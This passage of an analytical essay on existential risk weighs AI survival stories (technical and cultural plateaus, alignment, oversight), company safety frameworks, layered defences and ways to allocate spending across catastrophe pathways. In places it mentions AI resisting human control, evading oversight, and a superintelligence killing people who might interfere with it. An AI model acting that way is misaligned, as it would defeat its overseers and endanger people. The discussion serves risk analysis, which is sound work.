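- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the necessary research
- alignment, in which powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity
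- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

They treat these as four layers of protection and multiply the probabilities of failure, as for the barriers on a single pathway. One of their imaginary forecasters, the "alignment fan", gives a technical plateau a 10% chance of success, a cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The probability of destruction is then

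0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of preventing destruction, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to the chance of survival, which is only about three times as high for the optimist.

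They find serious difficulties with every story. Progress and investment in AI make a technical plateau hard to count on, and a ban would require rival countries to give up a race each wants to win. Powerful AI may compete with people for resources and resist their control. Oversight depends on fallible people and tools, but it would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of a plateau would need to give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of succeeding without one to get the risk down to 5%.

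Asking how humanity survives puts the burden of proof on optimists, as Cappelen and colleagues intend. This can bias estimates of the risk upwards. Each survival story sounds speculative on its own, and a forecaster who slightly lowers all four probabilities makes disaster look much more likely. The list might also be incomplete, and a fifth layer with a 50% chance of success would halve every estimate of the risk. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that one could add a category for other survival stories, but see no obvious reason to think this would vindicate the strong optimist.

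A forecaster could also make the opposite error by forgetting that the carelessness or rivalry that defeated a ban and alignment would probably weaken oversight too. Support theory suggests a further problem for all these methods, because the same reader could think catastrophe more likely after reading a list of disasters and less likely after reading a list of survival stories.

Soares's disagreement with Cappelen and colleagues goes beyond presentation. He thinks several things must all go right for humanity to survive, while they think one success is enough. If four things each have an independent 50% chance of going right, humanity has a 6.25% chance of surviving if it needs all four and a 93.75% chance if it needs only one. Better estimates of each chance would not settle whether solving alignment is sufficient when the companies building AI are reckless.

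The answer may depend on what "alignment" means. For Cappelen and colleagues, it means that no extremely powerful AI, including any that a terrorist might control, has goals that lead it to destroy humanity. This is much more demanding than aligning one company's models. They count a loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a world in which AI governs while leaving people fairly free in their personal lives. Someone who considers that world an existential catastrophe, because humanity's potential is permanently lost, should expect a higher total risk. Cappelen and colleagues also set aside other dangers to humanity, and mention in a note that advanced AI might reduce some of them.

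### What company verdicts leave out

AI companies face the narrower question of whether a particular model is safe enough to release. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's frontier policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which all deal with catastrophic misuse, especially cyber attacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies also assess whether models could speed up AI research, and increasingly whether they show signs of misalignment. They publish the results for each domain in documents such as the system cards that accompany new models.

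When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. That assessment helped show whether the safeguards were needed, but it gave very little information about total existential risk because it covered only one danger from one model.

Safety verdicts for separate domains can't be added up to give the overall risk. A finding that a model is below a danger threshold doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, and even a reliable probability that the model could help make a weapon would leave out whether anyone would use the weapon and whether humanity would recover. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives four examples of AI catastrophe: disrupted transport, failed power grids, new pathogens and military escalation. Each has its own causes and perhaps its own distribution of losses, with an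 unknown average and unknown extremes. One domain could produce frequent moderate disasters, while another could produce almost no disasters before one that kills everyone.

Analysts have also studied some domains in much more detail than others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a sudden loss of control in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones and causes human extinction. It notes that people discussing this danger tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios and risk models. In its model, most of the protection comes from halting development early, as systems approach dangerous levels of automated research. Anyone judging such a system would have to rely on indirect signs, since nobody can test the final step.

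The risk from AI in any domain depends on how well people can control it as well as on its capability. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt it. A model could become more capable without becoming more dangerous if safeguards improved enough. But capability and control have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a safety score, and a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control has failed.

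Governments also recognise a broader range of dangers than those that usually trigger company safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote to inform governments, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on employment and human autonomy. A model could pass every test for weapons and cyber attacks and still contribute to gradual disempowerment, which no test of a single model before release could detect because it comes from how millions of people and organisations use AI over many years.

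One company's safeguards don't apply to other companies' systems. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of releasing a system that leads to an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 18.3%. If one developer makes its systems perfectly safe, the total falls only to 16.6%, and by less if attackers switch to another company's model. The reduction could be much larger if the safe developer was well ahead of the others, or if the others adopted its methods.

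Openly released models are harder still to control, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the copy back. The 2030 essay concludes that refusals to answer dangerous questions can only delay misuse, and that people should use the delay to build other defences. It also warns that restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted companies would make misuse harder but concentrate power.

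## Measures that lower the total

Some measures could act on several pathways at once. Stored food, for example, could keep people alive after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Restricting one company's AI models, by contrast, acts on only part of one pathway.

### Targeted and broad measures

Beckstead (2013) distinguishes targeted ways of shaping the far future from broad ones. A targeted approach aims at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. A broad approach, such as improving education for talented young people, relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls between the two.

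This distinction is about how specific the intended benefits are, not how many pathways a measure affects. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* separates the number of causal steps between a measure and its effect from the number of causal paths. A food stockpile protects against several catastrophes in very few steps, because people eat the food and don't starve. Better education works through many paths and many steps, so its effects are much harder to trace.

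For total risk, the distinction is useful if "targeted" means acting on one pathway and "broad" means acting on many. Beckstead's talk from the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, draws a similar distinction between work on specific pivotal challenges and work on humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them.

A common argument for broad measures, also mentioned in the EA Forum entry, is that they have a better historical record than narrow ones. Nobody in 1900 could have worked on nuclear safety, but people could improve schools, science and government, and later generations benefited. This record is mixed evidence about existential risk, because scientific progress cured diseases but also made nuclear weapons and engineered viruses possible. Beckstead wrote that no one knew how broad or narrow the best approaches were.

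### Three layers of defence

One way to look for broad measures is to ask what could keep a dangerous event from causing human extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows humanity to survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. Against an engineered virus, DNA screening would be prevention, an early quarantine would be response, and isolated communities that the virus never reached would provide resilience.

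The layers combine like the barriers on a single pathway, so the probability that a pathway ends in extinction is

p = c × g × e.

Here c is the probability that a catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the probability that it ends in extinction if it becomes global.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves their product, p, but cutting one by a fixed number of percentage points lowers p more if that probability is small. Suppose c is 50% and the other two are 20% each, which makes p 2%. Lowering c by 10 points, to 40%, reduces p to 1.6%, while lowering e by 10 points, to 10%, reduces p to 1%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability people could halve the most times with the money they have.

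For a large asteroid, g is close to 1, because the damage is global almost at once and there is no early stage at which to contain it. Money should therefore go to deflecting asteroids or surviving an impact. When all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large budget should usually support each of them, since the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out. A small budget may do more good in a single layer.

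The layers can also interfere with one another. Travel restrictions might slow the spread of a disease but also delay research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out such interactions and doesn't show how to divide money between different risks.

### Surviving is not the same as recovering

The formula is about extinction, but an existential catastrophe can also leave survivors who never rebuild. Beckstead (2015) argues in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* that, with the possible exception of AI, disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people may threaten humanity's long-term future about as much as disasters that kill everyone. The smaller disasters are much more likely, so even a modest chance of never recovering from them matters a great deal. If such a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and there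 is a 5% chance that civilisation never recovers from it, the existential risk is 0.5%.

Beckstead thinks civilisation would probably recover, but history gives little basis for confidence. He cites estimates that the Black Death killed 17% to 45% of the world's population, but that was before the rapid scientific and economic progress that a modern disaster might interrupt. The 1918 flu and the two world wars came later, but each killed about 5% or less. Historians also disagree about what caused the progress, so it is hard to say what would end it. Beckstead worries about a disaster that mainly strikes the few regions strong in science, because researchers pass on many of their skills in person.

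His argument affects which measures look best. If e includes the chance that survivors never rebuild, a bunker that saves a few hundred people may lower e only slightly. Food that keeps hundreds of millions alive, including scientists, engineers and farmers, could lower it much more. Preventing a global catastrophe removes the danger of a failed recovery altogether.

### Closing one pathway or weakening five

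Suppose humanity faces five independent pathways to catastrophe, each with a 2% existential risk, for a total of 9.6%. Closing one pathway lowers the total to 7.8%. Leaving all five open but halving the chance that a global catastrophe on any of them ends in extinction lowers the total to 4.9%, which is about two and a half times as large a reduction.

| Measure | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
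| Close one pathway | 7.8% |
| Halve the risk on two pathways | 7.8% |
| Halve the risk on three pathways | 6.8% |
| Halve the risk on all five | 4.9% |
| Cut the risk by a fifth on all five | 7.7% |

A broad measure's advantage depends on how many pathways it reaches and how much it weakens them. Halving the risk on two pathways lowers the total about as much as closing one, as does cutting the risk on all five by a fifth.

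Small improvements can add up if they strengthen every layer. If a measure lowered c, g and e by a tenth each, the risk on each pathway would fall by 27%, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73. Applied to all five pathways, the measure would lower the total to 7.1%, which is lower than it would be after closing one pathway.

### Whether any real measure reaches all five

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate their scheme with five ways humanity could die out. The table shows where three broad measures would plausibly help, based on how each catastrophe would unfold.

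| Pathway | Refuges | Emergency food | International cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Yes, if the virus stays out | Little | Faster warning and response |
| An asteroid impact darkens the sky | Yes, if they have enough food | Yes | Shared tracking and deflection |
| A false alarm leads to nuclear war and a nuclear winter | Yes, if they have enough food | Yes | Fewer missiles on alert |
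| A proxy war becomes nuclear, and civilisation never recovers | Perhaps, by preserving knowledge | Perhaps | A lower chance of war |
| An AI kills people to stop them interfering with it | Little | No | Shared limits on development |

Refuges are least useful when an intelligent enemy is looking for survivors. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people in stocked bunkers could outlast many other disasters, but that a superintelligence could find and neutralise anyone it saw as a threat. Refuges also offer little protection against a danger that reaches every place people could live, such as a sufficiently powerful burst of gamma rays. Settlements on other planets might eventually protect humanity against that.

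Even against viruses, new refuges help only if everyone outside them would have died. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a proposal by Jebari for isolated underground refuges that are always occupied. Permanent occupation matters because a virus with a long incubation period could spread widely before anyone thought of taking shelter. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also cite Beckstead's argument that new refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

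Suppose refuges work against three of the five pathways, and people in them survive in a tenth of the cases where one of those three would have caused extinction. If the survivors rebuild in half of those cases, each of the three risks falls from 2% to 1.9%, and the total falls from 9.6% to 9.3%. These figures are invented, but a measure that seems to protect against extinction in general could easily have an effect this small.

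Emergency food helps mainly in catastrophes that ruin harvests. Stockpiles would help at first, but in a winter lasting several years, people would also need ways to produce food with little sunlight, such as growing bacteria on natural gas. Such food could save far more people than refuges could, and preserve the skills needed to rebuild. It would not stop a virus or an AI, though survivors of either might need it.

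Of the three measures, only international cooperation could plausibly help on every pathway and at every layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that even a regional war could weaken many defences by making countries less willing to work together. But there are many steps between a diplomatic effort and a lower risk of extinction. If guaranteed peace between great powers removed a tenth of the risk on each of the five pathways, in line with Ord's guess about total risk, the total would fall to 8.7%. This reduction is only about half what closing one pathway would achieve, and diplomacy cannot guarantee peace. Aligned AI might also help on every pathway, if it strengthened defences against the other dangers.

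There is little evidence on what these measures cost or how well they work. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, lists food stockpiles, stronger support between countries, and safeguarding people and knowledge among the possible measures. But it says it doesn't have a strong understanding of how more funding would reduce the risk, or of how well existing organisations have done.

Without such evidence, one can still calculate how effective a measure would have to be. If an emergency food programme cost as much as closing one of the five pathways, it would have to roughly halve the risk on two of them to be equally worthwhile. This is possible in principle, because two of the pathways involve ruined harvests. Refuges with the effect in the rough calculation would be worth building only if they cost less than about a sixth as much as closing a pathway.

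### The case for targeted work

A measure that reaches many pathways can lower the total less than closing the largest one would. Suppose one pathway has an 8% risk and four others have 0.5% each, for a total of 9.8%. Halving all five risks lowers the total to 5.0%, but closing the large one lowers it to 2.0%. Ord's estimates are also uneven, with unaligned AI the largest risk. If refuges and emergency food halved every other risk in his table, which is far more than anyone has reason to expect, the total would fall from 17.8% to 14.0%. Closing the AI pathway alone would lower it to 8.7%.

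Some specific threats may also be cheap to remove. For example, searching for large asteroids is a well-defined task, and astronomers can check how much of it they have finished. Removing a 0.1% risk lowers the total by only about a tenth as much as halving a 2% risk, but if it costs a hundredth as much, it lowers the total by about ten times as much per dollar.

Broad measures may also have effects too small to detect. If better schools lowered each of the five risks from 2% to 1.98%, the total would fall by 0.09 percentage points, and no study could find the difference. Donors could keep paying for years without learning whether they had achieved anything. Nobody can observe targeted work lowering the risk of extinction either, but its intermediate results are easier to check. A tester can order dangerous DNA under a false name and see whether the screening software catches it. Similar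 checks are possible for some broad measures with short causal chains. For example, engineers can find out how many people a food factory would feed, but not how likely those people would be to rebuild civilisation.

Existential security requires driving the risk from every pathway towards zero, so people must eventually deal with each one. Some broad measures, such as lasting cooperation, might do this for many pathways. Others only give people more time, which is valuable if they use it to find permanent solutions. The only options against pathways that nobody has identified are broad measures and research to find those pathways.

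### Dividing resources in proportion to risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that if existential risks are equally easy to reduce, or if nobody knows which are easier, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their contributions to total risk. A single donor should help bring the world's spending closer to this ideal, which may mean giving everything to one neglected danger.

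If money were divided in proportion to Ord's risk estimates, a little over half would go to unaligned AI. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-caused dangers would each get about 18%, and nuclear war about 0.5%. The share for unforeseen dangers would have to go to broad measures or to research into what those dangers are.

One can derive the rule by assuming that each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of the original risk. If xᵢ is the spending on a risk with probability pᵢ, the benefit of one more dollar is then

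k × pᵢ / xᵢ,

where k measures tractability. The best division makes this benefit equal for every risk, since otherwise moving a dollar would help. If k is the same for all of them, xᵢ must be proportional to pᵢ. This ignores the way risks overlap, so it works best when they are fairly small.

Critics object that the rule neglects tractability, which Ord makes little attempt to estimate. Researchers still don't know how to align very powerful AI, while much of biosecurity consists of engineering and regulation that people already understand. If each risk has its own tractability kᵢ, spending should be proportional to kᵢ × pᵢ. Ord estimates that unaligned AI poses three times the risk of engineered pandemics, so the two should receive equal amounts if pandemic risk is three times as tractable.

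As the objection shows, the rule is a starting point for people who know very little about tractability, and Ord states that condition. It would be a mistake to keep using it after learning that one risk is much easier to reduce. But guesses about tractability could be just as unreliable as guesses about risk. Ord gives each risk estimate a threefold margin of error, so the ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk could be anywhere from one-third to 27.

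A list of pathways also leaves out the causes they share. Someone who followed Ord's table literally would spend almost nothing on nuclear war and might overlook great-power conflict. A better way to divide spending would be to compare measures by their effects across all pathways.

### Reporting risk without creating false security

When officials or researchers announce that they have closed a pathway, the simplest way to help people avoid overestimating the change is to state the total risk beside each component. On Ord's figures, "we have eliminated engineered pandemics" and "we have lowered total risk from 17.8% to 15.0%" describe the same success, but only the second shows how much risk remains. If no credible total exists, giving a range or saying that nobody knows the total is better than leaving it out.

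A report should also keep an explicit entry for unidentified pathways, because the fault-tree experiments showed that people easily discount a vague "other" category. Any estimate for this entry is largely a guess, but omitting it treats the probability as zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular searches for unknown risks. When a search finds one, analysts should move some of the probability from this entry to a new row, unless the discovery gives them reason to raise the total.

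The report should then identify any pathways that may have become more likely because this one was closed. If a third of the risk from engineered pandemics moved to another weapon, the total in the example would be 16.0%, not 15.0%. The report should also mention any overlap with other pathways, so that readers don't expect removing a one-in-30 risk to lower the total by one in 30.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard these standards are to meet. The research organisation RAND produced it for the US government in response to a law Congress passed in 2022. The assessment covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

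On the first test, the assessment's summary gives no total, though it concludes that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade. Its figures for separate threats are too different in form to combine. Very large asteroids strike about once every ten million years, estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, and the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is "deeply uncertain".

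Many of these figures also give the chance of an event, not the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. Willis and colleagues put the annual chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.7% over a century. Ord's estimate of existential risk from all volcanoes is about 1 in 10,000, because he expects humanity to survive most eruptions. Adding the 0.7% to a total for existential risk would therefore greatly overstate the risk from volcanoes. Leaving out a total avoids false precision, and the summary describes the quality of the evidence for each threat. But an official who ended one of the six dangers could not tell from the summary how much risk remained.

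The assessment also has no entry for unidentified dangers, although its summary ends by mentioning risks that society might not yet know about. The omission wasn't entirely Willis and colleagues' choice, because Congress had named the threats it wanted assessed. It also isn't unusual. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* also has six main chapters, and none is devoted to unidentified dangers or to pandemics.

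The third test applies only in part, because nobody had closed any of the six pathways. The summary lists interactions among the hazards as one of four factors that drive changes in risk, and warns that AI could amplify the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. However, its table of possible measures has no place to record how a measure listed under one hazard, such as geoengineering under climate change, might affect the other five.
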